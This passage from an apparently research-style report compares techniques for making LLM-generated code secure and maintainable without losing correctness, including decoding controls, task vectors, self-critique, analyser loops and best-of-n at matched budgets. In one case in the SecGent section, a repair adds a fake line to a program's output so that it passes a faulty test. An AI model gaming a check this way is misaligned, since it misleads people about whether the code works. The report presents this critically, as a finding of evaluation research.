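- The security tasks had no functional tests. A manual check of 200 programs written at a temperature of 1 found that 94.5% kept the intended functionality. That is hard to square with the models' results on HumanEval's short tasks, where they solved only 10% to 35% on the first attempt at 0.2.

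Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer a better test in *CoGATE* because they used CWEval, which checks the same programs for both correctness and security. They measured the chance that at least one of ten programs was both correct and secure. For six unmodified open models, this chance rose by 0.9 to 2.8 points between temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8, then fell by 2 to 10 points at 1, where every model did worst. Lee and colleagues' rates rose by 14 points on average between 0.4 and 0.8.

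Variety raises scores on a measure based on ten attempts, so such small gains suggest that most of the improvement Lee and colleagues found would disappear if the programs also had to work. The evidence favours a low temperature for generating a single program, and perhaps 0.6 to 0.8 for someone who generates ten and can test them for both correctness and security. All of these security results come from open models with at most 16 billion parameters, so the best temperatures for current models may differ.

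### Reasoning effort

For many closed models, the main setting is now reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model produces while working on a problem before it answers. The model's answer continues from this reasoning, so a line about SQL injection can raise the placeholder's score above that of the insecure alternative, whereas changing the temperature never alters which of the two scores higher.

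It is less clear whether more reasoning improves the code. Kadam cites a BigCodeBench study in which modestly reducing the number of reasoning steps often left the success rate on standard tasks unchanged. Other researchers found that reasoning models use a lot of computation on simple problems for little benefit. A lower reasoning setting may therefore do little harm to correctness for ordinary functions.

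The evidence on how reasoning effort affects security is indirect. Reasoning models gained more than most others from BaxBench's general security reminder, but they also differed in training and size. In Kabanov's study, planning notes didn't reliably lead to secure code, but explicit instructions to list threats and review the result helped a lot. The content of the reasoning may therefore matter more than its length.

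On maintainability, Kadam knew of no study that had directly measured whether longer reasoning leads to longer code. A link is plausible because one common training method biases models toward longer answers, especially wrong ones, but this bias may lengthen the reasoning and not the finished program.

A developer can test the reasoning effort setting by running the same tasks at two levels and counting how many programs work and are secure, work but are insecure, or fail. The output limit needs to be generous because reasoning often counts towards it. Otherwise, the program can be cut off at the higher setting, which looks like a loss of correctness. Longer answers caused the same problem in the early version of Siddeeq and colleagues' experiment.

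### Forcing and forbidding tokens

Constrained decoding gives more direct control. To forbid a token, the software sets its probability to zero and shares that probability among the remaining candidates. In the example at a temperature of 1, forbidding the insecure option leaves the placeholder with 73% and the broken candidate with 27%. The joint rate triples, from 24% to 73%, but the pass rate falls from 91% to 73% because some of the insecure option's probability moves to the broken candidate.

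CodeGuard+, a technique from Fu and colleagues, constrains decoding with phrases that a secure solution should contain and phrases it should avoid. Requiring a phrase is harder than forbidding one because the decoder has to find a suitable place for it. It can do this by extending several partial programs in parallel, inserting the required tokens into some of them, and continuing with the most probable programs. A program can still fail after meeting every constraint, because a required phrase satisfies its constraint even in the wrong place.

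Huang and colleagues tested CodeGuard+ on five open models with 18 short tasks, generating 100 programs for each. The last two columns show the pass rate minus the joint rate.

| Model | Working, before | after | Working and secure, before | after | Working but insecure, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 91.0% | 88.8% | 69.6% | 71.2% | 21.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 80.9% | 82.1% | 61.9% | 70.3% | 19.1% | 11.8% |
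| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 81.7% | 82.4% | 57.0% | 76.5% | 24.7% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.4% | 87.6% | 68.8% | 75.8% | 22.6% | 11.8% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 84.9% | 77.1% | 61.8% | 63.8% | 23.1% | 13.2% |

The joint rate rose for every model, while the pass rate fell for three and rose slightly for two. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B gained almost 20 points on the joint rate with no drop in its pass rate. Seed-Coder-8B gained two points on the joint rate, but its pass rate fell by almost eight. A simple safety instruction in the prompt worked much better for that model, raising its joint rate to 74.5% and its pass rate to 86.1%.

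Like an oracle reminder, a constraint works only against weaknesses that someone has foreseen.

DeepGuard uses a softer version of the same idea. During training, each token gets a value between −1 and 1, which rises when the token appears in secure examples and falls when it appears in vulnerable ones. For instance, `format`, which programmers often use to paste text into commands, got −1, while `subprocess`, part of a safer way to run other programs, got 0.75. Before the model starts writing, a small network estimates how risky the prompt looks. The software scales the values by that estimate and adds them to the token scores. If this lowered the score of the insecure option in the example by 0.5 and raised the placeholder's by 0.5, both would score 1.5 and have a probability of 45%.

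This adjustment helps on risky tasks but hurts on ordinary ones. With Seed-Coder-8B, it raised the joint rate on the security tasks from 61.5% to 80.7% and the pass rate by almost two points. On HumanEval, which has no particular security risks, it lowered the pass rates of three retrained models by 4.9 to 7.5 points. A fixed value for a token can't reflect how the token is used. For example, `format` is dangerous in a database command but harmless when a program prints a table.

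Recalculating the adjustment as the program grows could help, but doing so at every token made generation 35 times as slow. Switching the adjustment off for code that handles no untrusted input is simpler and requires no retraining.

### Co-decoding with a security model

A fixed list of tokens ignores context, so another approach, co-decoding, adds a small security model trained on secure code. This model proposes each token, and the software accepts or rejects it. CoSec+, a 2025 method, accepts the token if the main model's probability for it, divided by the security model's, is above 0.3. Otherwise, it draws a token from the main model.

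Suppose the security model gives the placeholder a probability of 90% and the main model gives it 30%. The ratio is 0.33, so the software accepts the placeholder. If the main model gives it 20%, the ratio is 0.22 and the software rejects it. This prevents the security model from inserting code that has a low probability under the main model.

Hu and colleagues identified a flaw in this rule. The less certain the security model is, the more easily its proposals pass. When it is uncertain, it spreads its probability over many tokens, so it might give its proposal 1% while the main model gives the same token 0.5%. The ratio is then 0.5, so the software accepts what is little more than a random guess.

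CoGate, the paper's own method, ignores the security model for any token where that model's confidence is below a threshold. One version measures confidence by the probability of the model's top token, the other by how concentrated the whole distribution is. At the lowest threshold, CoGate behaves like CoSec+, and near the highest it doesn't change the main model's output. In tests with StarCoder-7B, interventions did more harm than good at a threshold of 0.1, helped most between about 0.5 and 0.7, and had no effect above 0.9.

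The version based on the whole distribution raised the single-attempt joint rate on CWEval for all six models. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the rate rose from 13.6% to 19.8%, compared with 16.4% for CoSec+. The HumanEval pass rate rose for five models and fell for StarCoder-7B, from 19.5% to 15.2%. Co-decoding therefore need not consistently reduce correctness, although these results come from different tasks.

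A higher temperature flattens the security model's probabilities as well as the main model's. At a temperature of 1, CoSec+ did worse on the ten-attempt measure than no intervention for three of the six models. The version of CoGate that uses the whole distribution still helped all six.

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* that CoSec, the original version of the method, roughly doubled generation time because it runs a second model. It also lowered the pass rate of all six models they tested. The joint rate rose by two to three points for four of the models and fell by three to five for the other two.

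### Task vectors

Wang and colleagues' own method changes the model once, before anyone uses it, and then generates code in the normal way. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The researchers trained one copy of a model to favour secure code and another to favour vulnerable code, using 803 pairs of programs that do the same job. Subtracting the original weights from those of each copy gives two task vectors, which are lists of the changes that training made. They combine these as follows:

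new weights = original + secure vector − θ × insecure vector

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.53 in the secure copy and 0.46 in the vulnerable one. The secure vector is then +0.03 for that weight, and the insecure vector is −0.04. If θ is 0, the new weight is 0.53, the same as in the secure copy. If θ is 1.5, it is 0.50 + 0.03 − 1.5 × (−0.04) = 0.59, because subtracting the insecure change moves the weight further in the secure direction. A user can adjust θ without retraining the model.

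This works only if the two vectors capture the difference between secure and vulnerable code. Ordinary training on secure and vulnerable programs produced vectors that pointed in similar directions, probably because both copies learned the general style of the examples. Subtracting one from the other would remove useful skills along with insecure coding patterns. Wang and colleagues got better results from a training method that focuses on the tokens where the two programs in a pair differ. For four of the six models, the vectors then pointed in largely opposite directions.

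Of the seven values of θ tested, 1.5 gave the highest joint rate on average. At high values, the joint rate fell for some models, and a manual inspection showed that the programs were less likely to work. The table gives results for two of the tested values and for the original model.

| Model | Working: original | θ = 0 | θ = 1.5 | Working and secure: original | θ = 0 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
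| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 88.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% | 66.5% | 70.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.2% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 60.0% | 80.2% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 82.9% | 78.6% | 80.9% | 57.6% | 63.1% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 87.8% | 84.7% | 84.2% | 66.1% | 64.0% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 89.4% | 93.4% | 89.2% | 61.2% | 65.2% | 74.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 88.2% | 82.6% | 88.4% | 58.2% | 64.2% | 70.6% |

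Between θ = 0 and θ = 1.5, the average joint rate rises from 67.8% to 78.9%, while the average pass rate stays at about 88%. Most of the models gain security in this range with little or no loss of correctness. The losses at higher values look more like a real trade-off, although the best value differs between models.

Wang and colleagues chose 1.5 using the same 17 tasks that the table covers, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new tasks. They also tested the setting on 12 tasks with types of weakness that were not in the training pairs. The pass rate and the joint rate both rose for all six models, the joint rate by 2 to 39 points. With so few tasks, a change on one or two of them can move these averages by several points.

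The security figures also depend on CodeQL, which missed most of the vulnerable programs in Dai and colleagues' manual check. Wang and colleagues' tasks all involve a security risk, so they don't test whether the new weights make ordinary code worse, the way DeepGuard's token adjustment did on HumanEval.

The method takes little compute, but it requires the ability to edit a model's weights. For each model, training both copies took less than two hours on a single GPU, and the modified models generated code almost as fast as the originals.

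## Spending more calls on critique, tool feedback or extra samples

Most of the stronger decoding controls need an open model, but anyone can call a model more than once. The extra calls can be used to critique the code, repair it based on a tool's report, or make more attempts at the same prompt. Most published techniques of this kind appear to improve on a single call, but few do clearly better than generating the same number of programs and keeping the best one.

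### Three ways to spend four calls

Suppose a user has four calls to spend on the email function from the start of this report.

With self-critique, the model writes the function, is asked to list the faults in its code, and then rewrites the code to fix them. Each round of critique and rewriting takes two calls, so four calls are enough for a draft and one full round.

With tool feedback, a program critiques the code and the model revises it using the program's report. A static analyser might report that line 4 builds a database command from a variable. A profiler, which measures how much time or memory each part of a running program uses, might report that the inner query takes nearly all the time. Running the tool takes no model call, so four calls cover a draft and three revisions. Many of these loops also have a gate, a rule that rejects a revision if it fails a test.

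With best-of-n, the model generates four programs from the original prompt. Software discards those that fail the available tests and ranks the rest, for example by the number of analyser findings. It then keeps the top one, without sending the results back to the model.

### When the model is its own critic

Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI) prompts a model to review its answer and then use that review to improve it. In *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024), Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared RCI with other prompting techniques on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 150 descriptions of security-sensitive tasks. They looked for weaknesses mainly with Bandit and used CodeQL as a second check. They found RCI the most promising technique in both Python and C.

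That result covers only security, and code can also get fewer warnings because the model deleted the risky part, as happened with PromSec and SVEN. Where researchers have measured correctness, self-critique has sometimes lowered it. Kadam cites RefleXGen, which gives the loop a memory of past repairs and lowered one model's pass rate from 86.7% to 69.8%. GPT-4o's pass rate on contest programs also fell when it criticised and revised its own attempts to make them faster.

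Vague requests for improvement can make code less secure. Shukla and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Kadam describes, had GPT-4o repeatedly "improve" ten secure programs in C and Java. Across four styles of request, the number of critical vulnerabilities rose 37.6% after five rounds. Programs that had become more complex also tended to have more vulnerabilities. The experiment covered only ten programs and one older model, but *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar result. After ten rounds, 43.7% of GPT-4o's revision chains had more vulnerabilities than the code they started from.

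One reason may be that the same model writes and critiques the code. If it missed the risk of SQL injection when writing a query, it may miss it again when reviewing the query, and each rewrite may also remove a needed check. Olausson and colleagues, whom Kadam also cites, compared self-repair with drawing an equal number of fresh programs. The gains in correctness were often modest and sometimes absent, and were limited by the quality of the feedback.

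### When a tool is the critic

A tool at least brings information that the model didn't have. Blyth and colleagues, in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), marked a few Bandit and Pylint findings in GPT-4o's code each round, with the most severe security findings first, and asked for a revision. Over ten rounds, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45.1% to 13.4%, while the pass rate rose from 36.7% to 46.6%. (Kadam, who reports these figures, elsewhere gives 38.2% and 47.8% for the pass rate.)

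The gate explains why the pass rate didn't fall. Each program gets a fitness score based on its findings, and the score is minus infinity if any test fails. The loop keeps a revision only if its score is no worse than the previous one, so it rejects any revision that breaks a working program. If the program was already failing, its score can't get worse, so the loop accepts any revision, including one that works. The number of programs that pass the gate's own tests can therefore increase but not decrease.

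The rise of about ten points thus comes partly from having more attempts, and ten fresh samples might have produced a similar rise. The fall in Bandit findings is also less impressive than it looks, because Bandit provided the feedback and was then used to measure the result.

The form of the feedback strongly affects how fast the code runs. *EffiLearner* (2024) gives the model a profile of the time and memory used by each line. With CodeLlama-70B, this cut execution time by 9.6%, but when the model received only the program's total time and memory, execution time rose by 51.9%. From a total, the model can learn that the email function is slow, but it needs the line-by-line figures to see that the query inside the loop is the problem. EffiLearner works only on programs that already pass the visible tests, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell by at most half a percentage point.

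Tools can also approve bad revisions. In a user study that Kadam cites, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL. When *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* used a static analyser to decide which revisions to accept, the share with hidden security damage rose from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyser's rules don't detect the removal of protective checks.

### Tests written before the code

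Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, tried to get around both problems by having the model write tests. Their system, SecGent, works like this:

1. It picks the five entries most relevant to the task from 944 weaknesses in the CWE catalogue. To find them, a model first describes how somebody might write the program insecurely, and the search uses that description.
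2. The model writes one functional test and one security test, before any code exists.
3. The model writes the program from the task and the five entries, without seeing the tests.
4. If the program fails a test, the model gets the error output and proposes a repair. It has two tries.
5. A repair replaces the program only if it passes a test that failed before and fails none that passed before.

CWEval's own tests, which are hidden from the system, determine whether the final program works and is secure. The table shows percentages across all 119 tasks, with one program per task.

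| Method | Gemma 4 26B: working | secure | both | Claude Sonnet 5.5: working | secure | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 70.9 | 52.3 | 49.9 | 84.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Weaknesses found by simple search | 71.3 | 75.6 | 67.6 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 86.6 |
| Coder and reviewer, up to three rounds | 78.0 | 68.6 | 64.2 | 89.9 | 88.6 | 87.9 |
| SecGent without repairs | 76.1 | 77.6 | 72.3 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
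| SecGent | 80.2 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 92.1 |

Correctness and security rise together here, but the repairs account for less than a fifth of Gemma's 27.2-point total gain and about a quarter of Sonnet's 10.9-point gain. Most of the improvement came from identifying likely weaknesses before the model began to write.

That knowledge can also make code less correct. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the simple search lowered the pass rate from 76.5% to 65.4%. One task asks for a function that stores values in the header of a web response, where an attacker can add lines by including a line break in a value. The model blocked the attack by accepting only a single language code such as `en-US`, but this also rejected ordinary lists of languages, the same problem as with the calculator's strict filter. SecGent's version rejected only line breaks. Its pass rate with this model was 77.0%, and its joint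 rate was 66.2%, compared with 54.6% for the plain prompt.

The tests helped mainly by catching programs that didn't work. Across five models, the gate kept 291 repairs. According to CWEval, 71 of these turned a program that was incorrect, insecure or both into one that was correct and secure, and 66 of those 71 programs hadn't worked before the repair. Another 11 repairs made a correct and secure program incorrect, insecure or both, often because the generated test was wrong. One test required a directory listing to include the directory's own name, which the command doesn't print, so the repair added a fake line to the output.

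A general request for security still reduced the share of working programs, even with a current agent that can run its own code. Al Mamun and Uddin ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 of the tasks. When told to check that the code behaved as specified, it wrote working programs 94.2% of the time. When told to make the code both functional and secure, that rate fell to 88.8%, while the share of programs that were both working and secure rose by only 1.2 points, to 87.9%. SecGent scored 93.3% on both measures.

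### Four samples on a table

Best-of-n has none of this machinery, and it can still improve two qualities at once. Suppose four samples of the email function turn out like this:

| Sample | Works | Secure | Maintainability issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 4 |

A user who picks a sample at random gets a working program 75% of the time, a secure one 50% of the time, and one that is both 25% of the time. A user who can test for both qualities can always get both by choosing sample 3, without anyone rewriting the code.

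An instruction acts before any code exists, by making some programs more likely and others less so, and it can make both secure programs and broken programs more likely. It may improve both security and correctness, as some security reminders did, but nothing checks the result. Selecting among samples happens after the programs exist, when both qualities can be measured, so it rejects a sample that gains security by breaking something.

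Selecting among samples improves only the qualities the user measures. Sample 3 has two maintainability issues, slightly more than the average of 1.75, because the user chose it without counting those issues.

Extra samples help less than they would if each result were independent, because a model tends to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others. If one program in four has both qualities, four independent samples include at least one such program 68% of the time. With the plain prompt, 49.9% of Gemma 4 26B's programs had both qualities. If every task had that same chance, five samples would include such a program 97% of the time. In Al Mamun and Uddin's data, they did so for 63.9% of the tasks.

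So even a perfect selector would have reached only 63.9%, while a single SecGent program reached 77.1%. The same was true for four of the five models, with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B the exception. The comparison isn't quite equal, because SecGent can use up to nine calls for one program, counting the search. But it does show that selection can't help if the model never writes a secure version. In that case, more knowledge about the task will help more than another sample.

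### The same number of calls for everyone

Most of the studies Kadam reviewed compare a technique that uses many calls with a baseline that uses one, but Kadam's own experiment gives both the same budget. The experiment's best-of-n method keeps the samples that pass the examples in the prompt, then ranks them by weighted findings from Pylint, Bandit and Safety (a tool that checks for vulnerable packages).

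This table averages the results for the four main models at four calls. Lower is better for issues and complexity, and higher is better for the other columns. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scored readability and maintainability from 1 to 5.

| Method | Issues per thousand lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge | CWEval joint rate | BaxBench joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 26.5 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 54.2% | 37.0% |
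| Quality instruction | 25.1 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 55.4% | 38.3% |
| Planning first | 23.6 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 53.2% | 37.2% |
| Self-critique | 24.1 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 53.4% | 39.2% |
| Second model call as reviewer | 22.7 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 55.0% | 39.5% |
| Retrieved guides and examples | 20.6 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 55.3% | 42.1% |
| Analyser loop | 10.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 60.5% | 41.7% |
| Best-of-4 | 19.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 58.0% | 42.9% |

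The instruction, planning and retrieval rows also include extra samples, sorted by the same ranker. The instruction and planning raised the issue counts when used with a single call, so most of their gain here comes from the ranker.

The issue counts favour the methods that use analysers, so the other four columns are a fairer test. Four models and four measures make 16 comparisons per technique. Best-of-4 matched or beat the quality instruction in all 16, self-critique in 15, and planning, the reviewer and retrieval in 13 each. A match means only that the difference was within the margin of error, which is wide on CWEval. Counting only differences outside that margin, best-of-4 won between four and nine of the 16 comparisons against each of these techniques and lost at most three. Its losses were mainly on cognitive complexity, where planning, the reviewer and retrieval each did better on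 two of the four models.

Human raters saw less of a difference. They scored every technique at most 0.19 points from best-of-4 on a five-point scale, which is within the margin of error.

The analyser loop, which follows Blyth and colleagues' design, removed about 62% of the maintainability issues on every model, far more than best-of-4 did. But the judge rated its code below best-of-4's on all four models. Its joint rate on CWEval was higher, but the difference is within the margin of error, and on BaxBench it was slightly behind for three of the four models. The loop is the better choice for a team that has to satisfy those particular analysers, but there is little sign that it makes code easier to read.

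The ranker doesn't measure speed, and best-of-4 scored about the same as a single call on Kadam's instruction-count measure. The other techniques usually beat best-of-4 on clock time, but most of those wins weren't confirmed by instruction counts. Kadam found no published method that picks among samples by instruction count, although a user with a profiler and a realistic input could easily do so.

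Retrieval is the only method here whose result looks different in another study. In Kadam's tests of Gemma 4 26B on CWEval, retrieval with four calls gave a joint rate of 48.5%, close to the 47.3% from the plain prompt with one call. Al Mamun and Uddin's simple search raised the same model's rate on the same benchmark from 49.9% to 67.6%, with one call to write the code. Kadam supplied passages from style guides and examples of secure code, while Al Mamun and Uddin supplied descriptions of weaknesses that the task might invite, with an instruction to write secure code. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the retrieved material is probably the main reason for the gap.

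### Sixty-six published techniques

Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, up to ten from each family, because ten techniques can't represent a whole literature. On its main target, one technique, CodeChain, beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, 22 did worse by more than the margin, and 43 differed from it by less than that. About two would be expected to win by chance even if none of the 66 were really better, so this result isn't good evidence that CodeChain works.

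The families use different numbers of calls, so Kadam also compared each with a version of best-of-n that used a similar number. This table shows how many techniques scored higher on every measure of their target, ignoring the margin of error. Multi-agent techniques split the work among several model roles, such as coder, tester and reviewer.

| Family | Median calls per task | Better than a single call | Better than best-of-n at a similar cost |
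|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.0 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Prompting | 1.9 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Retrieval | 3.1 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Decoding | 3.8 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Tool feedback | 4.9 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Self-critique | 5.1 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Multi-agent | 8.0 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The two columns on the right show why techniques should be compared at a matched budget. Of the 66 techniques, 51 do better than a single call, but only 19 do better than the alternative with the same budget, and the family that uses the most calls does worst. These results come from one mid-sized open model. A stronger model might make better use of a reviewer's comments, but the main experiment gives some reason to doubt it. On all nine models in its extended part, best-of-4 left fewer maintainability issues than prompting, planning, self-critique, the reviewer and retrieval.

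### When more samples make the choice worse

Best-of-n is limited by the quality of its tests and its ranker. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct, another 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. The chance that at least one program passes is 59% with four samples and 97% with sixteen. But half of the passing programs are wrong, so the chance of ending up with a correct one is 30% with four samples and 49% with sixteen, and it can't exceed 50% however many samples are drawn. The chance of accepting a wrong program also rises, from 10% with one sample to 49% with sixteen. Stroebl and colleagues, whom Kadam cites, show that any imperfect test imposes such a ceiling.

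Choosing the best sample is harder when the code must also be secure. In the four-sample table, functional tests alone would leave samples 1, 3 and 4, two of which are insecure, and an analyser may not distinguish the secure one. On CWEval, Kadam's best-of-4, which used an analyser-based ranker, raised Gemma 4 26B's joint rate by 3.1 points. Perfect selection from five samples added 14 points in Al Mamun and Uddin's experiment with the same model, so Kadam's ranker seems to have missed most of the possible gain.

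A ranker can also reward the wrong thing. If it counts findings, it will favour a program that avoids them by doing less, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. This may be what happened with Gemma 4 31B in Kadam's experiment:

| Samples | Issues per thousand lines | CWEval joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5 | 49.5% |
| 4 | 19.2 | 55.4% |
| 8 | 17.0 | 51.8% |
| 16 | 13.4 | 46.7% |

The issue count, which is close to what the ranker works from, keeps improving with more samples. The joint rate peaks at four samples and is lower at sixteen than at one, although that difference is within the margin of error. The two columns come from different tasks, so they can't show that the cleaner programs were the insecure ones. With Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, the joint rate rose from 74.9% with one sample to 86.3% with sixteen.

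A developer can avoid some of these failures by adding security tests to the selection step, holding back a few tests to check the selected sample, and stopping at a handful of samples unless scores on the held-back tests are still improving. Temperature seems to matter less. When Kadam drew the samples at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the difference in results was within the margin of error in 26 of 36 comparisons.

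### What the extra calls cost

The number of calls is a rough measure of compute. Kadam matched the number of calls, not tokens, and a call that reviews a program must also process the program's tokens. However, the self-critique, reviewer and analyser loops often stopped early and used only about 60% of their budget, while best-of-n used all of it. A loop that performs slightly worse but stops after two or three calls could still be the better choice.

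Kadam's requests cost about half a cent each on average, so four or sixteen calls for a single short function cost little compared with a developer's time. More elaborate designs quickly become more expensive. MapCoder, a multi-agent system that retrieves similar problems, plans, writes and debugs, used an average of 16.7 calls and 21,250 tokens per problem, compared with 640 tokens for asking directly. In one measurement of ChatDev, which assigns models the roles of a software company, code review took 59% of the tokens.

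A program can draw four samples in parallel, so best-of-4 takes little longer than a single call. Rounds of criticism take longer because each one can start only after the previous one finishes.

For an agent working on a whole project, one "call" is an entire run, and extra runs barely improved correctness. Kadam ran thirteen models four times on each DeepSWE task and kept the run that did best on the project's visible tests and the analysers. Compared with a single run, the change in pass rate ranged from −3.3 to +5.2 points. On the four main models, no change exceeded the margin of error.

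## Telling a real trade-off from an artefact of the test

A lower pass rate after an attempt to improve another quality does not by itself show that the improvement reduced correctness. The gain and the loss may come from different programs, the model may have memorised the benchmark, or a few tasks may have flipped from pass to fail by chance.

### Six checks, in order

The order of the checks matters because some failures make the later checks pointless. For example, a margin of error is of little use if the two figures were measured on different programs.

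1. Score both qualities on the same programs. Dai and colleagues explain why researchers often don't. Most security datasets have no functional tests, and functional benchmarks such as HumanEval are so simple that nearly all solutions count as secure.
2. Compute the joint rate. Al Mamun and Uddin tested CodeGuarder, which adds explanations and examples of vulnerabilities to the prompt, on four open models. On average, the pass rate fell from 73.0% to 60.1% and the secure rate rose from 54.2% to 59.6%, but the joint rate barely moved, from 51.7% to 51.9%. The fall in the pass rate was therefore matched by a fall in working but insecure programs.
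3. Give every method the same number of calls. In Kadam's experiment, self-critique with four calls clearly beat a single call in 7 of 16 security comparisons, but it never clearly beat the best of four samples.
4. Repeat the test on tasks newer than the model's training data. Kadam reports that when OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, every frontier model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.
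5. Check that the difference is larger than the margin of error. AutoSafeCoder, a multi-agent system, lowered the HumanEval pass rate from 90.85% to 87.80%, which is only five of the 164 tasks. Many comparisons also produce some large differences by chance. Kadam found 536 differences from best-of-n that exceeded the margin, and 494 remained after a correction for this.
6. Measure the improved quality with a tool that the method did not use. Otherwise the gain may exist only in that tool's count.

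A result that passes all six is good evidence of a trade-off for that method, model and set of tasks, but another method may still improve both qualities.

### Ten points lost on old tasks

Kadam's clearest example is Gemma 4 31B on HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, from a single plain call. Every technique had four calls, which the three retrained models used for best-of-4. Gemma 4's training data ends in January 2025, so it doesn't include the tasks in the last two columns.

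| Technique | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench, February–April 2025 | Contests after 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality instruction | +1.9 | +10.8 | +0.4 |
| Planning first | −10.5 | +14.3 | +2.9 |
| Analyser loop | −9.9 | +9.6 | +0.8 |
| Self-critique | −11.1 | +9.0 | −1.5 |
| Second model call as reviewer | −3.8 | +15.1 | +1.1 |
| Retrieved guides and examples | −9.7 | +14.4 | +1.3 |
| Best-of-4 | −2.1 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
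| Retrained on clean solutions | −8.7 | +8.4 | −0.4 |
| Retrained to prefer cleaner solutions | −10.6 | +7.9 | +0.3 |
| Retrained by reinforcement learning | −7.7 | +9.9 | +0.4 |
| Pass rate of a single call | 96.1% | 69.9% | 27.7% |
| Margin of error | ±3.2 | ±5.8 | ±6.3 |

Seven techniques lost 7.7 to 11.1 points on HumanEval+, but all seven gained on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Losses as large as those on HumanEval+ would have exceeded the margin on the new contests, but none appeared there.

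The other checks further weaken the case for a real trade-off. At an equal budget, the reviewer's loss shrinks from 3.8 points to 1.8, which is within the margin, although the seven larger losses remain. The correctness and maintainability figures also come from different tasks, so we can't tell whether the programs that broke were the ones that became cleaner.

The analyser loop cut maintainability issues by 62%. But cognitive complexity, which the loop didn't optimise, changed by less than the margin, and the model judge's score rose by only 0.2 on a five-point scale. If the ten-point loss was real, there was little gain in return beyond a better analyser report.

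### Memory or a ceiling

Kadam offers two explanations for the pattern. The first is contamination. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and a model that has memorised a solution may repeat it when given a plain prompt. Planning or revising could lead it to write a different, incorrect solution. The technique would then have disrupted the model's recall, with little effect on how well it solves new problems.

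Another possible explanation is a ceiling effect. Gemma already passed 96.1% of HumanEval+ tasks, so it could gain only about six more but lose nearly 158. Suppose a technique breaks one in ten working programs and repairs one in 25 failing ones. A pass rate of 96% then falls to about 87%, while one of 28% stays almost the same because there are many more failures to repair. In this case the technique really does break working code, but the repairs hide the damage on hard tasks.

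A high score can also fall because luck helped to produce it, but this effect is probably too small to explain a ten-point loss. Across Kadam's experiment, the typical variation between repeat runs was about 0.4 times the margin of error, which would be just over one point here. The quality instruction and best-of-4 also stayed within the margin of the original score, so a high starting score doesn't mean that every technique will reduce correctness.

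Results from a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, fit both explanations. It started at 81.3% on HumanEval+, and every technique tested on it raised the score, by 0.3 to 8.1 points. It had more room to improve, but it may also have memorised fewer solutions.

The new contests can't settle the question because their tasks are both unseen and hard. New tasks on which Gemma scores about 96% would distinguish between the two explanations. If the losses reappeared there, contamination could not be the cause. Losses of less than about six points may also be too small to detect in the contests.

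### The exception on new tasks

Claude Opus 5.5 did lose correctness on DeepSWE, whose project tasks became public about a month after the model's training data ended. A single run solved 75.2% of the tasks. Planning, the analyser loop, self-critique and retrieval each lowered this by 6.7 to 8.9 points, just beyond the margin of 6.7. Neither explanation fits well here, because the tasks were new and the model had plenty of room to improve.

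The equal-budget check makes this result less convincing. The best of four runs solved 71.9%, and all four techniques were within the margin of that figure. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started from similar pass rates, but their results with the same techniques ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 0.6.

This is the best sign in Kadam's data that such techniques can break code on unfamiliar tasks. But DeepSWE measures only correctness, so the result isn't evidence of a trade-off, which would require the code to have improved in some other way.

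### What 737 published results can show

Kadam's literature review classified 737 results. In 561 of them, a technique improved the quality it targeted. For those 561, the table shows the effect on correctness, with a range that allows for classification errors.

| Effect on correctness | Results | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 257 | 136–340 |
| No clear change | 51 | 24–78 |
| Fell | 27 | 11–44 |
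| Mixed | 65 | 31–98 |
| Not reported | 161 | 83–225 |

Even at the least favourable ends of the two ranges, increases outnumber decreases by about three to one. The 161 unreported results are a bigger problem. If correctness fell in all of them, there would be 188 decreases, still fewer than the 257 increases. Counting the mixed results as decreases too would bring the total to 253, almost equal to the number of increases. That assumption is extreme but consistent with the published figures.

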